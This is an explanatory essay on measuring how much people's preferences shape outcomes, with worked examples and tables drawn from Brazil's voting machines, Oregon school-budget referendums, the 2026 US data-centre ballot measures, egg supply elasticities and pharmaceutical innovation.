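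Inventing the figures would mean lying to legislators about their voters. It would be more honest to survey several hundred people in each district, draw 25 of their answers at random, and send the legislator the result with the sample size clearly stated. In an evenly divided district, about 42 per cent of such samples would differ from the true figure by 10 points or more, so reported opinion would vary by chance while actual opinion stayed the same. Samples from a district with 70 per cent support would rarely show 35 per cent, so researchers would have to compare legislators whose districts had similar results in the full survey. Legislators might also sensibly discount a sample of 25, so the experiment could understate their response to a real change in opinion.

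It would need many legislators too, because chance patterns in small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. With four kinds of report, four kinds of proposal and only 70 legislators, the estimate would average about 0.09 bits even if every legislator threw the report away unread. With 2,346 legislators, it would average about 0.003 bits. Researchers can estimate this error by shuffling the reports among legislators in the data and recalculating.

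Even then, the result would describe what individual legislators propose, while voters are affected by what the whole legislature decides. Town councils are small and numerous enough to study collective decisions directly. Researchers could send every member of a council the same report, vary the reports across several hundred towns, and record the road budgets that the councils passed.

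## Voting machines in Brazil: laws and their results

Most research on legislatures stops at what politicians vote for, but most people care more about what happens afterwards, such as whether roads get repaired. Brazil's switch from paper ballots to voting machines gave a researcher a rare chance to look for effects on state budgets, clinics and the health of newborns.

### Votes that didn't count

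Until the mid-1990s, Brazilians voted for state legislators by writing a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot. The instructions were also written, although 23 per cent of adults could not read or write a simple note. The ballot didn't list the candidates because there were too many. In 1998, the state of São Paulo had 1,265 for its legislature alone. Officials discarded any vote that was blank or didn't match a candidate. In 1994, the average municipality lost 35 per cent of its votes for the state legislature this way. Some of these were protests, but Fujiwara (2015) argues in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* that such a large number probably reflects mistakes.

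The new machines had a keypad like a telephone's. Voters typed a candidate's number, and the screen showed the candidate's name, party and photograph, or a warning if the number was wrong. The electoral authority mainly wanted to count votes faster and more cheaply, but the machines also made voting much easier for people who struggled to read.

In 1998 there weren't enough machines, so only municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters received them. The authority announced this threshold in 1998 but applied it to the 1996 register, so towns couldn't add voters to qualify. Fujiwara could therefore compare towns just above and just below it. Just below the threshold, 78 per cent of votes were valid, and the machines raised this by about 12 percentage points. The share of valid votes did not differ across the threshold in 1994, when everyone used paper, or in 2002, when everyone used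 machines. Turnout was also the same on both sides. The rise was about 15 points where illiteracy was high and 9 points elsewhere.

These results did not require anyone's preferences to change. Paper ballots had kept some people's preferences from affecting the election result, and the machines restored that effect, though not equally for every preference. *Winners and Losers of the Ballot* reports that candidates with a realistic chance gained votes at the expense of those without one, perhaps because they were better at giving voters the information they needed to use the machines.

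### From budgets to birth weights

Each state elects its legislators statewide, so comparing neighbouring towns can't show whether the machines changed state policy. Fujiwara instead used differences in when states' voters switched to the machines. Suppose 80 per cent of one state's voters live in large municipalities, but only 20 per cent of another's do. Most of the first state's voters would have switched in 1998, and most of the second's in 2002. If the machines increased health spending, it should have grown faster in the first state after 1998 and faster in the second after 2002.

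The share of state budgets spent on health followed this pattern. Another cause could explain this only if it favoured the same states and then reversed on the same schedule. State GDP, poverty and municipal health budgets did not follow the pattern, which makes another cause less likely, although Brazil has only 27 states to compare.

Fujiwara looked at health because richer Brazilians often pay for private care, while poorer ones depend on public clinics. The table gives the estimated effects of moving a whole state from paper ballots to voting machines. The last two rows cover only mothers who had not completed primary school.

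| Outcome | Average | Effect (points) | Standard error | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of state budget spent on health | 9.9% | +3.4 | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Mothers with seven or more prenatal visits | 36.2% | +6.9 | 4.0 | 0.56 |
| Babies weighing under 2.5 kg | 7.7% | −0.53 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The budget is an enacted policy, a prenatal visit is a delivered service, and a baby's weight is part of the state of the world. The effects are 34, 19 and 7 per cent of the respective averages, so they shrink at each step. They also shrink when measured in standard deviations, which account for how much each outcome normally varies between states and over time. But the estimate for visits is too imprecise to rule out zero, so the order of the last two is uncertain. Fujiwara found no reliable effect on visits or birth weights for mothers with more schooling, which is consistent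 with the effects coming through public clinics.

The three rows may not form a single causal chain, because the machines could have changed other policies that affect babies. The extra health money came out of the rest of the budget, mostly administration and planning, and nobody knows what was lost there. From Poverty to Power's *How introducing electronic votes in Brazil saved lives and increased health spending* (2017) overstates the result in its title, since Fujiwara measured birth weights, not deaths. The Brazilian evidence on deaths is weaker. Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020), in *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, found that mortality among under-fives fell when municipalities elected women as mayors, but whatever led voters to choose a woman might also have helped children.

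### Two steps, two errors

People's influence can shrink at each step from their wishes to the law to the result. In an invented country, people are equally likely to want more clinics or fewer. The law goes against their wishes 10 per cent of the time, and the number of clinics moves the opposite way from the law 20 per cent of the time. The result matches people's wishes if both steps go right or both go wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74.

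| | Average causal effect of preferences | Information about preferences (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Result | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The result keeps 60 per cent of the average effect but only about a third of the information. The loss of information follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If preferences P affect the result R only through the law L, then

I(P; R) ≤ I(P; L)

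No one can learn more about what people wanted from the clinics than from the law. The two are equally informative only if the result preserves everything the law revealed about people's wishes. The information about people's wishes in the result also can't exceed the 0.28 bits that the law conveys to the result, even if the legislature follows those wishes perfectly.

That rule does not hold for average effects when the outcomes have different units. For example, a small increase in a town's budget, such as an extra $10,000 for chlorine, may prevent thousands of illnesses.

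Women's suffrage in the United States had large effects of this kind. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2008) found that legislators changed how they voted as soon as women gained the vote, and that local public health spending jumped. Fujiwara, citing Miller, reports that health-related spending rose 36 per cent within a year and 81 per cent after five years. The money paid for door-to-door hygiene campaigns, and child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent, or about 20,000 deaths a year. Only deaths from infectious diseases that hygiene can prevent fell, so general prosperity is unlikely to explain the decline.

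Those campaigns worked because bacteriologists had recently discovered how such diseases spread. If women had won the vote in 1840, legislators might have responded just as quickly, but they wouldn't have known which campaigns would keep children alive.

### When the world follows people more closely than the law does

Preferences often affect results by routes other than the law, whereas the data-processing inequality assumes that the law is the only route. Suppose residents want shops either open or closed on Sundays, and the law goes against their wishes 10 per cent of the time. When the law matches their wishes, the shops comply. When it doesn't, residents still get their way half the time, because shopkeepers won't open for customers who stay at home, and some will break the law for customers who turn up. The shops then match residents' wishes 95 per cent of the time. The average effect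 of preferences is 0.90 on the shops and 0.80 on the law, and the information about preferences is 0.71 bits for the shops and 0.53 bits for the law.

People's wishes can also affect outcomes through officials, without a new law. Fujiwara mentions anecdotal evidence that a Brazilian legislator can get a clinic working in less than a year by asking the state government. A crude record of the law can make it look as if this happened even when the wishes took effect through a law. If researchers record only that a clinic bill passed, and not how much money it provided, they may learn more about people's wishes from the clinics than from that record.

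India's pollution rules show how much these other routes can matter. The government began a plan to clean up the Ganges in 1985 and later extended it to other rivers, covering 164 cities. Greenstone and Hanna (2014), in *Environmental Regulations, Air and Water Pollution, and Infant Mortality in India*, compared cities that joined the plan with others and found no improvement in any of three measures of water quality. A count of enacted policies would still have recorded the plan as a success. By March 2009, officials had approved sewage treatment projects in 152 of 165 towns, but construction had started in only 82.

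Rules on air pollution worked better. From 1995, new petrol cars in the four largest cities had to have catalytic converters, which clean exhaust fumes, and the rule later spread to 45 more cities. Five years after a city adopted the rule, its airborne particles were lower than earlier trends implied, by 19 per cent of the late-1980s national average. Greenstone and Hanna also report a 69 per cent fall in sulphur dioxide, but this is harder to attribute to the converters, because power stations produce most of that gas and its trend changed a year before the rule took effect. The estimated fall in infant deaths, 0.64 per 1,000 births, was far too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

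Greenstone and Hanna cautiously conclude that Indians wanted cleaner air more than cleaner rivers. Campaigners took their demands to the Supreme Court, which ordered catalytic converters and followed up on enforcement, while responsibility for the rivers was split among agencies with little power or money. A study of how legislators respond to voters would miss this influence through the courts. The evidence about demand is only suggestive. The *Times of India* mentioned air pollution about three times as often as water pollution, but that could be because the air was worse. The converters seemed to work better in cities with higher literacy or more press coverage of air pollution, but only one of the six comparisons was statistically significant.

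Wealthier households could also buy bottled water or boil tap water. The quality of their drinking water therefore depended on their preferences even though the river's quality did not, and they had less reason to press the government to clean the river.

### Judging influence by results

The best reason to judge influence by results is that people usually want clean rivers rather than river plans. Results also capture influence that never passes through a law, such as the road crews' ability to leave town. But researchers may study a result that people didn't ask for. In a 2011 survey, 60 per cent of Brazilian women listed more doctors among the two main improvements the government should make to public health care, and 57 per cent said the main problem was waiting or difficulty being seen. For these women, prenatal visits may be a better outcome to measure than birth weights.

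Results are also noisy, but the noise matters less for totals over many births than for individual births. Suppose a state is equally likely to use paper or machines, and the machines cut underweight births from 7.7 to 7.2 per cent. Knowing which system the state uses provides only about 0.00007 bits of information about whether a particular baby is underweight. But among 100,000 births, the machines would prevent about 530 cases, while chance would typically shift the total by only about 80. Knowing the system therefore provides almost one bit about the total, if nothing else changes the rate. Recessions and epidemics do change it, so the real figure would be lower.

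Fujiwara chose newborn health partly because it can respond quickly to better care, but some results take decades to appear. Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018), in *Women's Suffrage and Children's Education*, studied effects that could be measured only after children grew up. They point out that educational gains depend on whether suffrage raises spending and then on how much schooling responds to it. They found large gains in education for disadvantaged children who grew up after women could vote, especially black children and white children in the South. Earnings also rose, except among black Southerners, for whom the benefit seems to have ended with education.

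Other effects fade or vary with the election cycle. Public spending rose once women could vote, but some of the early gains did not last (Morgan-Collins 2018). Antunes's *Voting Technology, Franchise Extension, and the Political Budget Cycle* finds that health spending in Brazil peaks as elections approach, so a study of election years alone would overstate the usual level.

No government can control every result. Residents who want milder winters can't change the weather, whether they live in a democracy or a dictatorship. We therefore can't tell from results alone whether a government ignores people or tries to help and fails. We can tell if we measure the law, the service and the result separately, which also shows where an improvement would do the most good. In the invented country with the clinics, the average effect of preferences on the result would rise from 0.48 to 0.60 if the legislature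 never made mistakes, or to 0.80 if officials always carried out the law.

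## School budgets and data centres on the ballot: veto and steering

In the 1970s, 22 American states required a referendum on local school taxes and budgets. Residents vote directly in a referendum, but officials usually write the proposal, and residents can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much control this leaves voters.

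### Take it or leave it

Economists had usually assumed that competition between candidates pushes public spending to the level the median voter wants, since a candidate who promised any other level would lose to one who promised that level. Romer and Rosenthal instead modelled a single official, such as a school superintendent, whom they called the agenda setter. The setter proposes a budget. If most voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback set by law, such as zero or last year's budget. The setter knows what voters want and tries to pass the largest budget possible, perhaps out of a sincere belief in schools.

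Suppose the median voter wants a budget of $100 million and the fallback is $60 million. Suppose also that voters dislike a budget that is too high exactly as much as one that is too low by the same amount. The fallback is $40 million too low, so a majority will accept anything up to $40 million too high, and the official can pass $140 million. As long as voters want more than the fallback, the general rule is:

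largest budget that passes = 2 × budget voters want − fallback

If voters come to want $110 million, the official can pass $160 million. The budget has risen by twice as much as the amount voters want, so the outcome is very sensitive to their preferences. But the budget is now $50 million above what they want, instead of $40 million.

Suppose instead that the official wants only $120 million. That budget passes whether voters want $100 million or $110 million, so the same change in preferences has no effect. If voters wanted $120 million, they would get it, but only because the official wanted it too. With a veto, outcomes can therefore swing with people's preferences without matching them, or stay the same when preferences change.

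Voters would do better if they could refuse every budget above $100 million until the official gave in. But refusing leaves them with $60 million, and most of them would prefer $139 million.

The fallback matters as much as the voters' wishes. If it fell to zero, the official could pass a budget of $200 million, and if it rose to $90 million, only $110 million. Voters can therefore be better off when officials can spend a fair amount without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. Once the fallback is at or above what the median voter wants, no budget larger than the fallback can pass.

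Their other example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more voters will pay for a new one, although its condition doesn't affect the best size for the replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, a proposal can pass even though every voter would have preferred a cheaper design.

A yes-or-no vote on a fixed proposal conveys at most 1 bit about what voters want, while a free choice among sixteen budgets can convey up to 4. But the final budget can contain more information than the vote, because the official adjusts the proposal in advance to what voters will accept. If voters are equally likely to want any of sixteen budgets above the fallback, the budget-maximising official passes a different amount for each, so the final budget carries the full 4 bits. Every proposal passes, so the votes alone contain no information about preferences.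 Voters never get the budget they want, even though the bits alone would suggest that they have perfect control.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts came close to fitting the model. Each district could spend a certain amount without a vote, based on its spending in 1916 and growing by 6 per cent a year. By 1971, each dollar of that base had grown to about $25, but some districts had started with a large base and many with almost nothing. Current officials couldn't alter this fallback amount, so it is a better cause to study than last year's budget. However, districts that spent heavily in 1916 may still have differed from the rest in other ways.

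Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that schools needed a fallback of about $211 per student to stay open. Officials in districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14 per cent higher than officials in districts just above it, with a plausible range of roughly 4 to 25 per cent based on the standard error. Closure was a real threat, since a few districts where voters rejected the budget had to close their schools for several months.

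The simple model did less well above the threshold. It predicts that a higher fallback leads to lower proposals, but proposals were about 1.8 per cent higher where the fallback was 10 per cent higher. Ladha and colleagues had expected that a higher fallback could either raise or lower proposals when officials are unsure who will vote. The evidence therefore supports the idea that officials can exploit the threat of closed schools, but it doesn't support the formula above.

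Voters' beliefs about the fallback also mattered. The state gave districts an average of $229 per student, and voters behaved as if this money didn't exist. Ignoring it alone raised proposed spending by about 30 per cent. It also made the fallback look worse than it was, because most districts could have kept their schools open with the state's money.

Rejecting a budget did little to change it. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed the first proposal, and the other 42 all passed one by the fourth attempt. In 32 of those 42, the second proposal was within 3 per cent of the first, and 16 districts asked for the same amount again. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, had predicted that officials would ask for less each time. Ladha and colleagues suggest that later votes brought out more supporters, and that some opponents changed sides as closure came nearer. They cite a Michigan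 district where voters rejected a budget and then passed the same one, apparently because more women with school-age children voted the second time.

From 1987 to 1990, Oregon guaranteed each district at least the previous year's budget in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between districts, because the rule changed while the districts stayed the same. But the safety net can also keep budgets higher than voters want. In the earlier example, once $140 million has passed, it becomes the next year's fallback, and voters who want $100 million can no longer get a smaller budget by voting no, except as inflation reduces the real value of the $140 million.

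All of this evidence concerns changes to the fallback. Nobody in Oregon intervened to change what voters wanted, so the prediction that budgets move twice as far as voters' wishes still rests only on the model's assumptions.

### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on whether to allow data centres, the large and power-hungry buildings that house computers for AI and other services. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Fortune counted 45, as quoted in Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026). Both counts include only one result in the industry's favour. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorted the 41 for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of elections:

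| Question on the ballot | Measures | Voters' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Yes |
| Ban some, such as the largest | 12 | Yes |
| Stop new ones for six months | 3 | Yes |
| Apply zoning rules | 2 | Yes |
| Require a public vote on large projects | 2 | Yes |
| Require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Yes |
| State opposition (non-binding) | 2 | Yes |
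| Rezone land or permit data centres on it | 5 | No |
| Approve terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | No |
| State support (non-binding) | 7 | No |
| Require a review of large developments | 1 | No |

The last row, Harwood, North Dakota, is the one exception, but even there residents were voting on whether to require an independent review and a public hearing for future projects, not on whether to have a data centre. The measure would not have affected the project already under way (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). It lost by 325 votes to 105. The mayor said it could have affected other businesses too and would have been a financial burden on a city of Harwood's size. Its supporters told Minot Daily News that the campaign against it played a major role in its defeat (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026).

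If one result in 41 differs from the rest, the results have an entropy of only about 0.17 bits each, so each can contain at most that much information about what its town wanted. The first votes in Oregon, where 69 of 111 proposals passed, had an entropy of 0.96 bits each. The figure for data centres is low because nearly every town wanted the same thing (actual variation). Each town could still have decided the other way (possible variation), so each vote had a capacity of 1 bit, and it would be wrong to conclude from the entropies that the Oregon votes mattered almost six times as much.

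Recording the answers as "yes" and "no", instead of for and against the industry, would raise the entropy to 0.93 bits. But nearly all of the increase comes from the wording of the questions. Some towns voted on a ban, where opponents of data centres had to answer "yes", and others voted on a permit, where opponents had to answer "no".

In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters approved a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, covering nearly a million square feet (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*).

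Nobody in Trenton could vote for a limit of 100 megawatts. If residents dislike limits that are too strict and too loose equally, and took 250 megawatts as the alternative, then anyone who wanted a limit below 137.5 megawatts, halfway between 25 and 250, would have voted yes. Someone who wanted 100 would also have accepted a total ban. The result is therefore good evidence that most voters wanted something much smaller than the planned building, but not that they wanted 25 megawatts. Officials don't always write the question, and Romer and Rosenthal thought their model also suited citizens' initiatives, because putting a rival proposal on the ballot is costly.

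### What happened after the votes

Courts helped determine what voters could decide. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Trenton's measure had to go to a vote, as Kasler (2026) reported in *Data center ban in southwest Ohio city must go before voters*. Three weeks later, Shakur (2026) reported in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* that the same court had blocked a measure to restrict data centres in Wilmington. Wilmington's residents did vote on four proposals to rezone land for industry, and rejected them all. So they could veto rezoning proposals but couldn't pass their own restrictions on data centres. Residents of Frederick County, Maryland, couldn't veto their county's data-centre zone, because a judge ruled that the county's charter didn't allow a referendum on it, as Law360's *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules* reports.

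Winning the vote didn't settle the matter either, because Prologis sued Trenton on 12 November, arguing that the ban could not apply to a project that already had permits and on which it had spent more than $42 million. Construction was continuing four days later (Knobel, 2026, *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions*). The city said it would defend the ban, but a group of residents asked to join the case, arguing that the city and Prologis "share a common goal" (Nissley, 2026, *Trenton residents intervene to protect voter-approved data center ban after developer’s challenge*). Their suspicion has some basis, since the city had changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centres and kept issuing permits while a resident's appeal was pending.

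Other developers have challenged temporary bans in federal court, saying the bans violate their right to due process (Law360, *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*). State legislators could also override the towns. *Voters want data center regulation* (Stein 2026), published by the research group Policy Matters Ohio the day after the election, warned against state bills that would make local regulation harder.

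### Is a veto the control that matters most?

If the worst outcomes are much worse than the rest, being able to veto them is arguably worth more than being able to choose finely among the others. People can recognise an unacceptable proposal without knowing how to design a school budget or a power grid. A veto conveys only one bit, but that bit may decide whether a town gets a 250-megawatt data centre, while choosing among sixteen paint colours for the same building conveys four bits and decides very little.

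The case for steering, meaning the ability to choose among outcomes or change the proposal, starts with what a veto can't do. Garrett and McCubbins point out in *When Voters Make Laws* that voters can't amend a proposal to bring it closer to what they want, and may have to choose between overcrowded schools and whatever borrowing plan is on the ballot. A veto also doesn't help people who want a change that nobody proposes. If voters want $100 million for schools, but the fallback is $60 million and the official is happy with that, the official has no reason to propose anything and voters have nothing to veto.

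The disagreement depends largely on the fallback, which is what happens if voters refuse. Wilmington's residents could reject rezoning with little to lose, because the land would stay residential. Oregon's parents risked closed schools if they voted no. In Trenton, work on the site had begun before anyone voted, so rejecting the building could no longer restore the untouched field. A veto is strong when refusing leaves people with a tolerable outcome, and voters seldom choose what that outcome is. Whoever sets the fallback or writes the proposal, whether a superintendent, a developer or an AI system that drafts the options, can greatly weaken the veto without removing it. So a right to refuse isn't enough evidence that people are in control, even on questions where refusing matters most.

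Voters can also get some steering power by replacing the people who make proposals. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that the data-centre disputes have led to recall elections, in which voters can remove officials before their terms end. Replacing officials is slower and less precise than amending a plan, but it can change what appears on the next ballot.

### Stakes, fineness and direction

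No single number can represent both kinds of control, so studies of influence should report stakes, fineness and direction separately. Stakes are the strength of the effect, in units people care about, such as dollars or megawatts. Fineness is causal specificity, measured in bits. Direction is whether the outcome moves the way people wanted, and how close it ends up to what they wanted.

The school example shows how differently these can come out. Suppose voters are equally likely to want any of sixteen budgets, from $70 million to $145 million in steps of $5 million, and the fallback is still $60 million. Stakes here are the change in the budget between the lowest wish and the highest:

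| Who decides | Stakes ($ million) | Fineness (bits) | Average gap from voters' wish ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters choose the budget | 75 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Official knows their wish and wants as much as possible | 150 | 4.00 | 47.5 |
| Official knows their wish and wants $120 million | 40 | 1.31 | 15.6 |
| Official always proposes $140 million | 80 | 0.95 | 20.0 |

The budget-maximising official scores highest on stakes and ties for highest on fineness, but leaves voters furthest from what they want. All four budgets rise when voters want more. If they fell by the same amounts instead, the stakes and fineness scores would be the same.

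For Trenton's vote, the stakes are the 225 megawatts between the limit and the planned building, the fineness is at most 1 bit, and the direction is the one voters chose. Those figures describe the vote's effect on the city's charter, but if the court rules that the ban can't apply to Prologis, the vote will have no effect on this building.

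## Eggs, meat and medicines: consumer demand as a cause

Anyone who dislikes a baker's bread can leave it on the shelf without having to win a vote, and if enough people do, the baker will make less of it or try another recipe. Economists use the term "consumer sovereignty" for the claim that buyers' preferences direct production in this way.

The phrase became known through a 1936 book by the economist William Hutt. He defined consumers as sovereign if they have not handed their "power to demand (or to refrain from demanding)" to political institutions for authoritarian use (quoted in Desmarais-Tremblay, *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers' Sovereignty*). Hutt meant this as an ideal for judging economic systems, not as a description of any real one. According to Persky's *Retrospectives* (1993), he cared less about efficiency than about who holds power in a free society.

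An earlier economist, Frank Fetter, had called the market "a democracy where every penny gives a right of vote". But some people have far more money than others. Suppose a town has room for one more shop. If 900 residents would each spend $2 a week at a bakery, and the other 100 would each spend $30 a week at a wine shop, the town gets the wine shop, although nine in ten residents wanted the bakery. Hutt thought everyone's preferences ought to count equally, and hoped that poor people's numbers would make up for their small incomes, since the goods they buy often get cheaper to make in bulk. His hope is more plausible for bread than for a treatment for a disease that mostly affects the poor.

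Sellers also shape what people want. Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, argued that producers create wants through advertising, so we can't defend production by pointing to the wants it satisfies. Hutt accepted that other people mould our tastes. Frederic Benham, of the London School of Economics, had addressed this kind of objection in 1938 by comparing the consumer to a monarch, who is still a monarch even if his slaves cajole him. Benham has a point about causation, because if people stopped wanting the advertised product, shops would stop stocking it, wherever the want came from. But advertising can confound estimates of how strongly wants affect production, much as the president's speeches did for defence spending, because a firm that has decided to make more orange squash will also advertise it more.

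Some goods are never sold because too few people want them. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) gives the example of a fruit seller who needs ten customers to cover costs. Five people eat only apples, and five prefer bananas but will settle for apples, so an apple seller can attract all ten. Then five people arrive who eat only bananas. A banana seller can now attract ten customers, and the apple seller is left with five and closes. The people who eat only apples get nothing, although their preferences have not changed. Waldfogel found something similar in 246 American radio markets, where the number of stations aimed at black listeners rose with the black population but did not rise with the white population, and may have fallen. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Waldfogel calls this "the tyranny of the market", which arises when fixed costs are high and groups want different things.

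### Where the missing eggs go

If people decide to eat fewer eggs, farmers will produce fewer, but output will usually fall by less than demand. How much less depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, S, is the percentage by which farmers cut output when the price falls by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity, D, written here without its minus sign, is the percentage by which shoppers buy more when the price falls by 1 per cent.

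Suppose shoppers want 1 per cent fewer eggs at the current price, and the price then falls by p per cent:

fall in output = S × p

fall in purchases = 1 − D × p

The price settles where the two are equal, so p = 1 / (S + D), and therefore

fall in output = S / (S + D)

For each egg that shoppers stop wanting at a given price, output falls by the same fraction of an egg. If S is 2 and D is 0.5, output falls by 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 0.8 eggs.

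Suppose people in a town that eats a million eggs a year want 10,000 fewer. The price falls by 0.4 per cent and farmers produce 8,000 fewer. Production doesn't fall by the other 2,000 because, at the lower price, other shoppers buy 2,000 eggs that they would not have bought before. If farmers couldn't change their output at all, S would be zero and every egg that one person gave up would go to another. If they could produce any quantity at the same cost per egg, output would fall by the full 10,000.

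The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimated this fraction for six foods in their book *Compassion, by the Pound*. The figures below come from Tomasik's *Comments on Compassion, by the Pound* (2009). He took them from a draft of the book and warns that the published chapters may differ. The last column shows what each figure implies if the simple formula applies.

| If someone gives up | Total consumption falls by | Supply elasticity ÷ demand elasticity |
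|---|---|---|
| One pound of milk | 0.56 lb | 1.3 |
| One pound of beef | 0.68 lb | 2.1 |
| One pound of veal | 0.69 lb | 2.2 |
| One pound of pork | 0.74 lb | 2.8 |
| One pound of chicken | 0.76 lb | 3.2 |
| One egg | 0.91 egg | 10.1 |

Norwood and Lusk assumed that the supply of beef and milk responds only weakly to price, partly because cattle take a long time to breed and raise. But farmers have more time to adjust their herds over ten years than over one. If S rose from 2 to 10 in the earlier example, the fraction would rise from 0.8 to 0.95. Their estimates are therefore probably too low for people who change their diet permanently.

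They also assume that demand for only one product changes at a time. A forum discussion, *What is the current best estimate of the cumulative elasticity of chicken?*, explains why this matters. If someone gives up only chicken, chicken gets cheaper and other people switch to it from beef. If that person gives up all meat, every kind gets cheaper, so others have less reason to switch to chicken, and chicken production falls by more than the table suggests.

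The high figure for eggs depends partly on shoppers buying nearly the same number whatever the price. Checking this requires price changes that shoppers didn't cause. If people suddenly wanted more eggs, price and output would rise together, and the data would show how farmers respond to price rather than how shoppers do. *Americans Really Like Eggs*, an article in the newsletter Ag Data News, uses bird flu, which cuts production without changing how much people want eggs, and concludes that demand responds little to price.

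Tomasik argues that a single purchase usually changes nothing, since shops and farms deal in bulk, but that the rare purchases that do change an order change it by enough to make up for the rest. Suppose a shop orders chickens in cases of 100, rounding up to cover its usual sales, and its sales to everyone but you are equally likely to be any number from 900 to 999. If you buy a chicken, the shop always orders ten cases. If you don't, there is a one in a hundred chance that it orders nine. Ignoring any effect on price, buying a chicken therefore raises the order by exactly one chicken on average. Yet if you buy half the time, your choice and the order share only 0.005 bits of information.

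### What an elasticity leaves out

An elasticity is a local average effect, because it describes small changes from the present situation. It is also scale-free. Percentages are the same whether we count single eggs or dozens, in a village or across a continent, so an elasticity doesn't measure how much is at stake.

An elasticity compares percentage changes, so it is nearly useless when a market starts from almost nothing. In 1991, American health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and vaccination rose from almost zero to 90 per cent within a decade. Trials of new hepatitis B vaccines rose from 1.25 to 3.25 a year. Demand clearly grew, but Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* that any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms.

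An elasticity also doesn't measure how finely outcomes depend on preferences. Suppose shoppers in each of two countries are equally likely to want white, brown, rye or sourdough bread. Bakers in the first country make whichever kind shoppers want, while bakers in the second make only white. In both countries, bakers make 0.8 fewer loaves for each loaf that shoppers stop wanting. The elasticity is the same, but shoppers have 2 bits of control over the kind of bread in the first country and none in the second. Separate elasticities for each kind of bread would show the difference.

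### Which medicines get invented

Demand can also affect which products exist at all. This is hard to measure for medicines, because a good new drug enlarges its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around the problem by using the ageing of the American population. They divided drugs into 33 categories and calculated a potential market for each:

potential market = Σ (share of income an age group spends on the category × that group's total income)

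The sum covers all age groups, and the spending shares stay fixed, so the potential market changes only when the size or income of an age group does. Suppose people under 30 spend 0.2 per cent of their income on heart drugs, everyone else spends 0.8 per cent, and each group earns $500 billion. The market is then worth $5 billion. If the young group's income falls to $400 billion as its members age, and the older group's rises to $600 billion, the market grows by 12 per cent to $5.6 billion without any new drug causing the rise.

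Between 1970 and 2000, a potential market that was 1 per cent larger led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs and 4 to 6 per cent more drugs with a new active ingredient. These effects look implausibly large because actual use rose by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the potential market. Filson and colleagues therefore estimate that a 1 per cent larger actual market leads to 1 to 1.5 per cent more new drugs.

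The result held when Acemoglu and Linn controlled for public research funding and several other influences on the supply of new drugs. But when they left out antibiotics, the estimate for all non-generic drugs fell from 3.8 to 1.7 and was no longer statistically significant.

Their method compares categories within the same period, so it mainly shows demand moving research from some diseases to others. When they removed the controls for period, the estimate for non-generic drugs fell to 0.22. Other trends may have affected that figure, but it suggests that demand has more influence over which drugs companies invent than over how many. This comes closer to showing how finely outcomes depend on preferences than a single elasticity usually does.

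Later estimates vary widely. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used revenue from fourteen countries and found an elasticity of only 0.23, which implies one new drug for about every $2.5 billion in extra revenue. They suggest that discoveries are getting harder and that new drugs compete away some of the profit. Filson and colleagues add that profit margins are lower outside the United States, so a dollar of global revenue encourages less research than a dollar of American revenue. Adjusting for this gives an American elasticity between 0.23 and 0.58. Dubois and colleagues also had to fill in at least nine of each drug's twenty years of revenue, which could have pushed their estimate towards zero.

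At the other extreme, Blume-Kohout and Sood studied Medicare Part D, which expanded prescription coverage for older Americans, and found elasticities of 2.4 to 4.7. But they counted early clinical trials, many of which never lead to a drug, and measured only the initial response. Companies later cut back if they expect more competition. In one of Filson's earlier models, abolishing price controls everywhere nearly tripled the number of research programmes at first, but the number eventually settled about 50 per cent above its starting level.

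Filson and colleagues consider 0.25 to 1.5 a reasonable range for the long-run elasticity with respect to American revenue. Even within one market, the elasticity depends on the size of the change. As they read it, a simulation by Abbott and Vernon implies an elasticity of about 0.6 for price cuts of 10 to 25 per cent and 1.4 for cuts of 40 to 50 per cent. The elasticity is higher for deep cuts because they make many more projects unprofitable.

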